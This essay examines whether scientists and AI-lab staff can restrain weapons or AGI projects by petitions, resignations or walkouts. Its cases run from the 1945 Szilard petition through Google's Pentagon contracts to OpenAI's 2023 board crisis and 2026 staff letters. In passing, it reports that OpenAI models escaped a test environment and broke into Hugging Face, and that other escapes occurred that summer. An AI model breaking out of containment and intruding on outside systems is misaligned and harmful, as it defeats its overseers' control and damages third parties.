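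Szilard turned to a petition, and his first version opposed any use of the bomb "in the present phase of the war". Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, told colleagues at other sites that scientists should go on record with their moral opposition however small the chance of influencing events, and he did not expect much influence himself. He argued that people blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government, and that Americans could protest without risking life or liberty.

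Szilard moderated the text over several drafts, and Truman could have granted both requests in the final version and still bombed Hiroshima. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked him not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused. If Japan did refuse, Szilard asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

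The list of signers in *Szilard Petition*, a museum's reproduction of the text, has seventy names including Szilard's, so he had 69 co-signers, although the museum counts seventy. Some signers were senior, such as the physicist Eugene Wigner and the director of the biology division. Twenty were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and at least a dozen worked in biology or health. Two were drafted soldiers.

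Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, had meanwhile asked its director, Farrington Daniels, to poll the staff. The two men published the results in 1948. The 150 people who voted chose among five options:

| Option | Votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 |
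| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a new chance to surrender | 39 |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it in the war | 16 |
| Keep it secret and do not use it in the war | 3 |

Szilard could have read the poll as a victory, since 127 of the 150 respondents wanted something less than immediate full use. But a "military demonstration in Japan" might mean an explosion over an empty bay or a bomb on a naval base. If it meant the second, 92 people had voted for options that allowed an attack without a prior demonstration. Because the wording was so vague, anyone who had already decided to use the bomb could accept the result without embarrassment.

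The petition had mixed success elsewhere. Wigner took it to Oak Ridge, the project's uranium site in Tennessee, where it gathered signatures quickly until military authorities stopped it. They said it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Edward Teller meant to circulate it at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of giving in. Compartmentation also limited the number of signatures, since many of the project's workers did not know they were making a bomb and so could not object to it.

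Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, where Stimson's assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Groves was also looking for a way to punish Szilard. His search had begun by 4 July, the day Szilard assured his colleagues that they could protest safely, although the museum places it after the bombings. Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had told him at a meeting in Washington in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Dannen, 1995) explains that Groves could have had Szilard charged under the Espionage Act if he had revealed secrets.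 Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness".

The other signatories had less protection than a famous physicist. Officials later drew up lists that sorted them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Dannen, who found the lists in the National Archives, thinks it reasonable to conclude that officials used them for retaliation, though he infers this from their contents. Few of the signatories kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get a clearance, but others still objected to the work, so it is unclear how many the government had shut out.

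### Were the scientists powerless?

At a reunion many years after the petition failed, Rabi said that "we gave away the power" to people who were not responsible enough to hold it. His remark implies that the scientists once had some power, though many people have taken the petition's failure to show that they could not have influenced the use of the bomb. Time's *What the Physicist Saw* reports that the speech annoyed Harold Agnew, a physicist who had flown on the Hiroshima mission and thought science and the military should work together.

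The petition is a poor test of Rabi's claim because the signatories did not threaten to leave or stop work, and such a threat would have carried little weight. Their laboratory had finished its main contribution, and Groves had little reason to fear losing its junior chemists and biologists. Szilard dated the final text 17 July 1945, the day after the Trinity test of the project's first bomb in New Mexico. If all seventy signatories had resigned that day, the army would still have had its bombs and the crews to drop them.

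Cherwell remembered that before the war, when he and Szilard were both at Oxford, Szilard had proposed something stronger, that scientists agree among themselves not to work on lethal uses of the chain reaction. They would have been refusing before the work started, when physicists would have had the most power to prevent it. The fear of a German bomb made such an agreement nearly impossible, because Allied scientists could not expect their German colleagues to keep it, and Szilard himself set out to build a bomb before the Germans did.

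### What could a walkout in 1944 have done?

Groves was much more vulnerable to departures in the second half of 1944. That summer Los Alamos had to abandon its first design for a plutonium bomb and turn to implosion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's introduction to the second part of Bacher's interview. The first design would have fired one piece of plutonium into another like a shell from a gun. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Rotblat remembered the shaped explosive charges, known as lenses, as the main difficulty. If they did not produce a symmetrical blast, the bomb would blow itself apart without working. Bacher had just taken charge of bomb physics, and only a few people understood the lenses, so a dozen departures could have delayed the plutonium bomb for months.

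A walkout by the implosion specialists would probably not have stopped the uranium bomb. That bomb used the simpler gun design, and the army was confident enough to drop it on Hiroshima without a full test. Its timetable depended on the factories at Oak Ridge, where most workers did not know what they were producing. So a walkout might have left the United States with one bomb in August 1945 and a long wait for the next. Nobody can say whether Japan would still have surrendered when it did.

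The result would also have depended on what the scientists asked for. Suppose President Roosevelt considered abandoning the bomb as bad as a 150-week delay, and a walkout as bad as a 40-week delay, with 30 weeks for the lost work and 10 for the exposure. Under the bargaining condition, he should have abandoned the bomb only if the chance of a walkout was above 150 ÷ 40, or 375 percent, so he should have refused even if a walkout was certain. If the scientists had asked him only to promise to warn Japan before using the bomb, and he considered that as bad as an 8-week delay, he should have agreed if the chance of a walkout was above 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. The numbers are invented, but a threat to delay a project can rarely force its leader to abandon it and is much more likely to change how he uses the result.

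The larger problem is that few people at Los Alamos wanted to leave in 1944. Rotblat knew about the German program because Chadwick, who had access to secret intelligence, told him. Wilson said his colleagues did not realize until the end of the war how little the Germans had achieved. Even with more information, they might have stayed. Bacher doubted as early as 1943 that Germany would get a bomb, partly because captured radar sets showed how severely its industry was cutting back. He joined anyway, and remembered the war in the Pacific as looking "like a dreadful thing". By the time doubts spread in the spring and summer of 1945, the specialists had solved the hardest problems.

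The staff of an AGI project could face the same mismatch if the clearest evidence of danger comes from a model they have already finished training. Bacher's letter suggests a way around it. He set his condition when the project most needed him and tied his resignation to something that might happen a year or more later. In principle, a physicist could have done the same over the use of the bomb, by accepting a post in 1943 with a resignation that would take effect if the government refused to commit to warning the enemy first. Groves would have resisted that far more than he resisted a civilian laboratory, and few physicists would probably have thought to ask while Germany was undefeated.

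## What did the protests at Google in 2018 and 2026 change?

In 2018 Google employees protested against a military AI contract called Project Maven until the company agreed to let it expire. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and Maven has since become one of its main systems for finding targets. In 2026 Google staff tried to stop a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, but the company signed it.

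Both protests took place inside a private company selling to the government, so they are closest to the third form of state AGI project. The staff had influence only over what Google's managers decided to sell, not over what the Pentagon decided to build or whom it paid to build it.

### What Google supplied

The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. According to The Intercept, the military had 1,100 drones and wanted software to help analysts interpret their images and direct air strikes against the Islamic State. Google won part of the work that September as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The subcontract helped keep Google's role hidden.

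Google's tools identified and labelled objects in the footage, and human analysts decided what to do about them. Executives called the work non-offensive and said it would save lives. The objectors thought the technology was too immature for lethal situations, according to Reuters' *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018).

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Journalists then learned that Google had expected $15 million at first and perhaps eventually $250 million a year. Greene admitted in an internal email that her figure had been wrong. She had not corrected it earlier because she expected the correction to leak and cause more bad press.

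### The protest of 2018

The first people to resist were nine engineers in the cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine". They refused to build an "air gap", a feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relies on four current and former employees, who differ on the result. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, postponed the feature, and another said that the group got the feature's scope reduced.

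This was refusal in place, and it had some effect even though an air gap is not very difficult to build and Google could easily have found other people to build one. The nine were influential, and other employees admired them for refusing. Hölzle may have worried less about losing their labour than about the reaction if he gave the job to somebody else. The effect did not last, and by 2026 the Pentagon had an agreement to run Google's models on military networks cut off from the public internet.

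Most staff outside the cloud division learned about Maven in February 2018, five months after Google had signed the contract, and The Intercept and Gizmodo made it public in March. By the start of June, more than 4,600 employees had signed a letter declaring that "Google should not be in the business of war". More than 700 joined an internal group called Maven Conscientious Objectors, and some of them planned a public rally during a Google conference in July. Over 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

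Far fewer people resigned than signed. The Intercept counted nearly a dozen resignations, and Reuters counted at least 13. Bloomberg estimated that 4,000 signatures represented about 5 percent of the full-time staff, so roughly one employee in 6,000 resigned.

On 1 June Greene told the cloud division that Google would not renew the contract. The company would finish the work it had promised, which ran until March 2019.

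Thirteen departures could hardly have hurt a company of 80,000, and nobody has suggested that the people who left were irreplaceable. Publicity probably put more pressure on Google. Greene's email shows a senior executive so worried about leaks that she left a false figure uncorrected, and a rally outside a Google conference would have drawn more attention. Google also lost little by conceding. It broke no promise to the Pentagon, and gave up a small contract and the hope of a large one.

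### What happened to Maven

When Google withdrew, the Pentagon had nine months to find a replacement, and Google helped with the handover. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another technology company, which he did not name, would take over. Google had stopped building the software, but the new contractor would rent Google's ordinary cloud computing service, without its AI tools, for some of the work. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the arrangement.

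That December, Business Insider reported that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, had taken on Maven, according to AI News (2019). Palantir expanded Maven from a tool for labelling video into a system that now combines satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. It marks possible targets on a screen and proposes which weapons to use against them.

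The contracts grew accordingly. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract worth $480 million. Albon (2024) said in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the deal would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to $1.3 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* gives a figure of more than 20,000 users and cites reports that Maven helped the military process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 operation against Iran.

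In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. That status gives a system its own protected line in the Pentagon's long-term budget. In August another memo directed $244 million to Palantir through 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Pentagon Memo Directs $244M Funding to Palantir Through 2027*).

The protest therefore changed who built Maven, but the Pentagon still got it. The protest may have delayed the work in 2019, though there is no gap in the published accounts. A walkout from a state AGI project could end the same way if another company has people of similar skill. The outcome would be different if the first company already employed most of the people in the field.

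### A pledge that lasted under seven years

The staff also won a written policy. On 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The principles did not rule out other military work, and Google continued to seek it.

After the 2018 protests, Google was wary of defence projects for a while. It stayed out of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Fortune (2021) credits the employees for that. They probably deserve only part of the credit, since Google lacked security certifications that Amazon and Microsoft already had and might well have lost the bid. By 2021 Google wanted a share of a similar contract. Michael Brown, who then ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said that Google's managers had been "caught flat-footed"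 in 2018 by a group smaller than the company's own military veterans and their families. He thought the managers were better prepared by 2021.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He has since argued that the world has become more dangerous and that Google still follows the same underlying principle, that benefits must substantially outweigh harms. But an employee who could once object to a project simply because it was a weapon now has to convince the managers who want the contract that its benefits don't substantially outweigh its harms.

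The 2018 protesters had won a promise that Google's managers could withdraw without any outsider's agreement, and the workforce that won it had partly changed by then. Staff who win a concession from a state AGI project would face the same difficulty unless they got it written into a statute or a contract.

### The agreement of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google was still negotiating.

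About 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, to do everything he could to stop a deal that permitted mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control. In March, Dean and researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Signing was unusual for such a senior executive, since Google itself did not file a brief.

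In late April 2026, around 600 employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on 27 April. More than 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*. The employees argued that Google could be sure of avoiding harmful uses only by rejecting all classified work, because it would otherwise have no way to see what the military did with the models.

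Reports came almost at once that Google had signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the system is not intended, and should not be used, for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google cannot veto lawful uses, and it must adjust its safety filters if the government asks.

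The number of signatures rose to about 1,000, but managers told staff that Google was proud to work with the military. In May DeepMind's British employees asked the company to recognise two unions, after a vote that Stan (2026) reported as 98 percent in favour. They want Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI (AFP, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026).

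A few people resigned, mostly months apart. A director at Google handed in his notice in June, saying its management had lost its moral compass, according to Collins (2026), in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Two DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Liguori had already tried refusing to work while still employed. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she stopped work the day after the deal became known, using up sick leave and holiday. She did this alone, so Google could easily wait for her to come back or leave.

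The agreement was still in force when she left. The company's spokesman defended its process for reviewing such contracts and said staff had safe channels for raising concerns. Liguori told the BBC that people were afraid of retaliation and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

### An attempt to enlist one irreplaceable man

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to act on his estimate, discussed earlier, that ten people might stop a project. He resigned in June 2026 and published an account of his campaign in July. The account gives only his version of events, and it leaves out most of what people told him in private. He was also angry with several of them.

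Turner assumed that Google would not care about losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but would care about losing ten stars whom it could not replace. He then reduced the ten to one. He thought that if Dean told Pichai that he would leave over the contract, Pichai would worry more about the damage to Gemini than about the Pentagon's anger.

Turner also had a reason to avoid a larger group. Google could offer each senior member a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt that the others meant it and would stay too, which is Granovetter's cascade in reverse. Turner instead asked one person, Dean, to make the threat, and sought others' support for him. The petition was meant to show Dean that he had this support, and several senior employees had signalled that they would take a firm stand if he did.

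Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules so Dean would have something definite to ask for. The terms would require humans to control targeting and bar the military from using Google's AI to build profiles of people it was not already investigating. Seven senior staff, reporting to the chief scientist, would review military contracts. Pichai could overrule them, but each override would appear in an annual report to all AI staff. Turner hoped this would make it hard to weaken the rules quietly.

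Over lunch on 17 March, Turner proposed that Dean head the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has published little else about the conversation. He then sent his proposal to Hassabis, who referred it to two senior policy staff. Turner says that the staff never gave him an assessment, and that managers kept assuring him Google would not sign the kind of deal it signed a few weeks later.

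Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the agreement but never threatened to leave. His evidence that Dean made no threat is that the contract contains no binding limits, which Turner thinks a threat would have secured. But this assumes that a threat would have worked, which is what we want to find out. Dean might have threatened to leave and been ignored. He might also have decided he could do more good by staying, or found the terms tolerable.

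The case does show a weakness in relying on a few key people, because the plan then depends more on what each of them wants. Turner had a plan, a petition and allies, but none of it mattered once Dean declined to lead.

Turner had hoped that a public pledge from 2018 would help. Dean, Hassabis and thousands of others had promised not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that anyone who had signed it would have to leave a company that sold AI to the military without enforceable limits. The pledge was much weaker than Robert Bacher's 1943 letter of resignation, which named an event that everyone at Los Alamos would notice, the day the laboratory became military. There is no such event under an "any lawful purpose" contract. The military will not tell Google how it uses Gemini, so a signatory can stay for years without learning whether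 he has broken his word.

Dean left Google anyway in August 2026, when he and three well-known colleagues announced a new company that will automate research. Hassabis stepped back from running DeepMind on the same day. A spokesman said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell about 5 percent on the news, according to Fortune (2026), so investors seem to have agreed with Turner that such people matter.

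Nothing public links Dean's departure to the Pentagon. But he evidently had an excellent outside option, and Alphabet invested in his company and will supply its computing power. In the game of exit and voice, someone with such good alternatives may leave without first using them to bargain. An employer also has less reason to fear departures if it stays on such friendly terms with the people who leave.

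### The same dispute at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes just as Anthropic's deadline ran out in late February. Employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. By May, the published part of the contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of mass surveillance inside the United States. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google's contract lacks even that guarantee. He also found no sign that OpenAI's terms require it to remove safety filters on request. But he warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract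 and that other clauses might undo these protections.

Kalinowski's resignation can't explain the change by itself. She worked on robots, and the Pentagon was buying language models, so her departure did not threaten to delay delivery. It probably mattered because a senior person had publicly confirmed what outside critics were already saying. Customers may have mattered more, because OpenAI earns much of its money from subscribers who can easily cancel. Google's deal attracted less attention, perhaps because it looked normal by then.

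OpenAI's staff and customers obtained better terms, but the military still got the models. We would expect this kind of compromise from Gehlbach's account of exit and voice. Google's employees made a larger demand, that the company reject all classified work, and got nothing. Turner asked for less than they did and also got nothing, so a smaller demand might not have helped them.

### Why the staff had less leverage in 2026

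OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had already accepted similar terms, so Google's managers could say that refusing would only change who got the business. Amazon and Microsoft had been willing suppliers in 2018 too. The position of an engineer who wanted to leave had changed more. In 2018 she could move to another technology company and probably have nothing more to do with drones. By 2026 most of the leading AI laboratories, with the obvious exception of Anthropic, had signed the same kind of contract.

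Layoffs had made people more cautious. Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven (not the Fortune reporter), said that cost-cutting had weakened tech workers and that companies hope to replace some engineers with AI. This may help explain why 1,000 people signed in 2026, compared with 4,600 in 2018. It explains less about star researchers such as Turner, who had interest from OpenAI before he left, and Dean, who could raise money for his own company.

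The 2026 protest was also harder to organise. After Maven, Laura Nolan said, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Turner got round this by posting a message about the Pentagon in a DeepMind discussion channel. It drew more than 125 heart reactions, and he wrote privately about the petition to the people who had left them. But a DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the letter to Pichai, or even about the contract, because Google had never clearly announced it.

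The greatest change was probably in how the Pentagon responded to a company's refusal. When Google gave up Maven in 2018, a Pentagon spokeswoman said that the department valued its relationships with all the companies involved. By 2026, the Pentagon had just shown in its treatment of Anthropic that it would punish a refusal. Turner also noted that Google's other government contracts and its antitrust cases gave the administration more ways to hurt the company.

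Under the bargaining condition, the managers' decision depends heavily on what Google would lose by giving up the contract. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google would lose $500 million through departures and bad publicity if the staff carried out their threat. If giving up the contract would cost $100 million, the managers should yield when they think the chance of a walkout is above 20 percent. If giving it up would put $5 billion of other business at risk, they should refuse even when they are certain of a walkout. The staff are equally angry and hard to replace in both cases.

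Timing also weakened the 2026 protest. The 2018 protesters had over a year before the Maven contract expired, but the 2026 letter to Pichai appeared when negotiations were nearly over. Once Google had signed, Pichai could satisfy the staff only by breaking an agreement with a government that had just punished a competitor as a warning to others.

### Did anyone at the Pentagon remember 2018?

The New York Times reported in March 2026 that people at the Pentagon were reluctant to depend on Google because it had dropped a military contract under pressure from its employees. The researchers' signatures on the brief for Anthropic added to their doubts. According to a former official, some in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

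This is the best evidence that the petition and dozen resignations of 2018 had a lasting effect on the government as well as on Google, and were still influencing procurement eight years later. Turner thinks he contributed to the hesitation in 2026, since he had recruited Dean and several other signatories. That seems plausible, though officials who remembered Maven might have hesitated even without the brief.

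Google also still showed some caution. Bloomberg News later reported that in February the company pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially blamed a lack of resources. An obviously military project is easier to stop than a general agreement under which nobody at Google learns the purpose.

But the hesitation was brief and did not help the staff. The Pentagon signed with Google in April and announced agreements with six other AI companies at about the same time. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology policy, said the department would never again rely on a single provider. A customer that fears a walkout can protect itself by hiring several suppliers and making sure none has a veto. Officials running a state AGI project would also know this history, and they could recruit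 people who seem unlikely to refuse, long before anyone had a reason to resign.

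## Why could OpenAI's staff overturn a board decision in 2023?

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. No threat at Google came close to this, and few of the OpenAI staff who threatened to leave had to do so. But they were defending the chief executive against the body that was supposed to restrain him.

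### The board's power on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later set up a company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, an arrangement meant to keep investors from controlling it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked at OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting, so four votes were enough.

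The board therefore had a formal check on management, though a blunter one than the veto Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The board's surest way to stop a project it thought dangerous was to dismiss the person running it.

### Five days in November

At about noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman removed Altman, giving him at most ten minutes' notice. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but did not say what he had concealed. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned the same day.

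On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors agreed in principle to resign in his favour, then let the deadline pass.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. Murati wanted to rehire Altman. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Just before midnight, Nadella said he was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft, according to Fortune (2023).

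The staff letter appeared on Monday. Its signatories told the directors that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They added that Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to Gulf News. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 staff had signed, or 97 percent.

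The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the three outside directors were still refusing to resign. They gave way late on Tuesday, and on Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with two outsiders, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation found that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

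On Tuesday the directors still had every legal power they had used on Friday, and no court had ordered them to leave, but the company was about to lose almost all its staff.

### Why the directors gave way

Microsoft's offer made the threat easier to believe, since 770 people could resign and have new jobs the next day. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023).

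The offer also increased what the directors stood to lose from a walkout. Suppose, using invented figures, that they valued their control over OpenAI's work at 100 and would lose 60 of that by compromising. If the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would continue the same work and the directors would have no say in it, a loss of 100. The directors should then compromise if they thought the chance of a walkout was above 60 percent. Without Microsoft's offer, the staff might have scattered and the work slowed down. A cautious director might count that as a loss of only 40, and should then refuse to compromise even if a walkout was certain.

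OpenAI's directors had reason to fear that the work would continue without them after a walkout, whereas a president in a race would fear that a walkout might stop the work. The case is therefore weaker evidence about a state AGI project than it seems from the number of signatures.

Microsoft was a nearly ideal outside option for staff who wanted to change the board's decision rather than leave, because they could go there but were not tempted to. A current employee told Business Insider, in interviews relayed by Wccftech, that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which the employee considered the slowest of the major companies. Microsoft's promise to match everyone's pay was only verbal, and one employee doubted that it would cover the shares they would lose. Some staff later admitted that they had used the letter as a bargaining chip, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using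 open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), but the directors had to decide without knowing how many were bluffing.

The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) predicted that it would collapse without Altman. People who threaten to resign usually risk money they could keep by staying quiet, but many OpenAI employees expected to lose a large sum even if they stayed, unless Altman returned. The share sale went ahead after his reinstatement.

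Finally, the staff could talk to one another freely. They posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", on social media under their own names, so anyone could see the support growing. Senior executives signed the letter, and the Fortune reporter understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft it. An engineer who signed on Monday afternoon could see that she was joining her colleagues, her managers and her company's investors.

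### Did 97 percent of the staff agree?

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign. In May 2024 Toner said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. She was defending her own decision, but it is easy to see why employees might have feared this. By Monday evening, Altman's return looked quite possible and only 23 people had not signed.

The signing followed Granovetter's cascade model, with an added penalty for holding out. The first hundred people to sign took a risk and probably meant it. By the time 600 had signed, refusing was riskier than signing, so we can infer little about what the last hundred signers wanted. The directors could not tell the two groups apart, and doing so would hardly have helped them, because a company that loses even half its staff in a week is in serious trouble.

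Court evidence has not settled how many staff signed willingly. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the company's founding agreement reached a jury in 2026. The jury found that he had sued too late, and its verdict did not address why the staff had signed.

### The staff defeated a formal check

OpenAI's founders gave the board the power to overrule management. When the directors used it against the chief executive, the staff made it unusable by threatening to leave. The scientists in the case that opened this report refuse to work for the opposite reason, because a president has overridden a safety board.

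The staff who signed the letter were not necessarily opposing safety. The directors never told them about a particular danger, and an internal memo said Altman's dismissal was not a response to malfeasance. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of material for the board that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, including about safety. Fewer of the staff might have signed the letter if they had read this material first. A safety board in a secret project could easily make the same mistake, since it might be unable to show most of the staff the evidence behind its vote.

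Even so, staff can use the threat of leaving together to push for whatever most of them want. Suppose the safety board of a state AGI project halts a training run for four months. The engineers' large bonuses depend on finishing the run, and most of them think the board is too timid. They could tell the president that they will leave for private industry unless he overrides the board. He would then have both a reason and an excuse to do so.

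### The letter of July 2026

By 2026 OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, and the researchers who attracted the most attention were asking for more restraint. Their scarcity gave them leverage. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for top researchers had pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. If executives believe this, researchers can influence them without making threats.

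The largest joint statement was "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. It followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In it, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

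Some of the employers signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jakub Pachocki, who had resigned in support of Altman in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist. We therefore cannot treat this as staff forcing their employers to change course. Companies that fear losing ground by slowing down alone have their own reasons to want a government that can slow all of them down.

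The letter also had support from a much smaller proportion of staff than the 2023 letter did. In a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, then a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that the 1,386 signatories were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the frontier laboratories. At OpenAI, 394 people signed, or about 9 percent. The 2023 letter was a way for employees to protect the value of their shares, while a slowdown might well reduce it.

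### One resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that he thought Anthropic was racing to build it first because it believed itself to be the only responsible laboratory. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

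Several colleagues who were still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns. This unusual step gave others in the company some idea of how many people shared his view and made him harder to dismiss as one disgruntled man. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos never got such a signal, because he had to leave in silence.

It is harder to show that Coxon changed what Anthropic did. Four days after his posts, Altman publicly committed OpenAI to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and that month Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. But Amodei had signed the July letter, and Anthropic had already said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. The escapes from test environments that summer had also given both companies reason to act. Coxon may have made the companies act sooner, and he certainly gave them a larger audience.

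### A donation and two state bills

The evidence of staff influence is better for a decision about Greg Brockman's own money. He and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI regulation, and had pledged another $25 million for 2026. By February, some OpenAI employees were uncomfortable with how much he was giving to politics, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

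In September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more money to a group supporting President Trump. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which he explained that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, instead credited progressives' campaign against the group. Customers had also been urging one another to cancel ChatGPT over Brockman's donations. All of this could have contributed, but Brockman gave his own staff as a reason, in a message he had not written for the public.

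Brockman saved $25 million by making the concession. The group kept his first donation and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October, the group was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

Researchers also claim some credit for OpenAI's support of a transparency bill in Illinois and its last-minute support of an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson told Curi that the technology and how fast it is advancing ultimately drive the company's policy. Her sources close to the companies said executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. These accounts are compatible, because the researchers may have determined when OpenAI changed its position and which bills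 it backed, while the political backlash made some change likely anyway.

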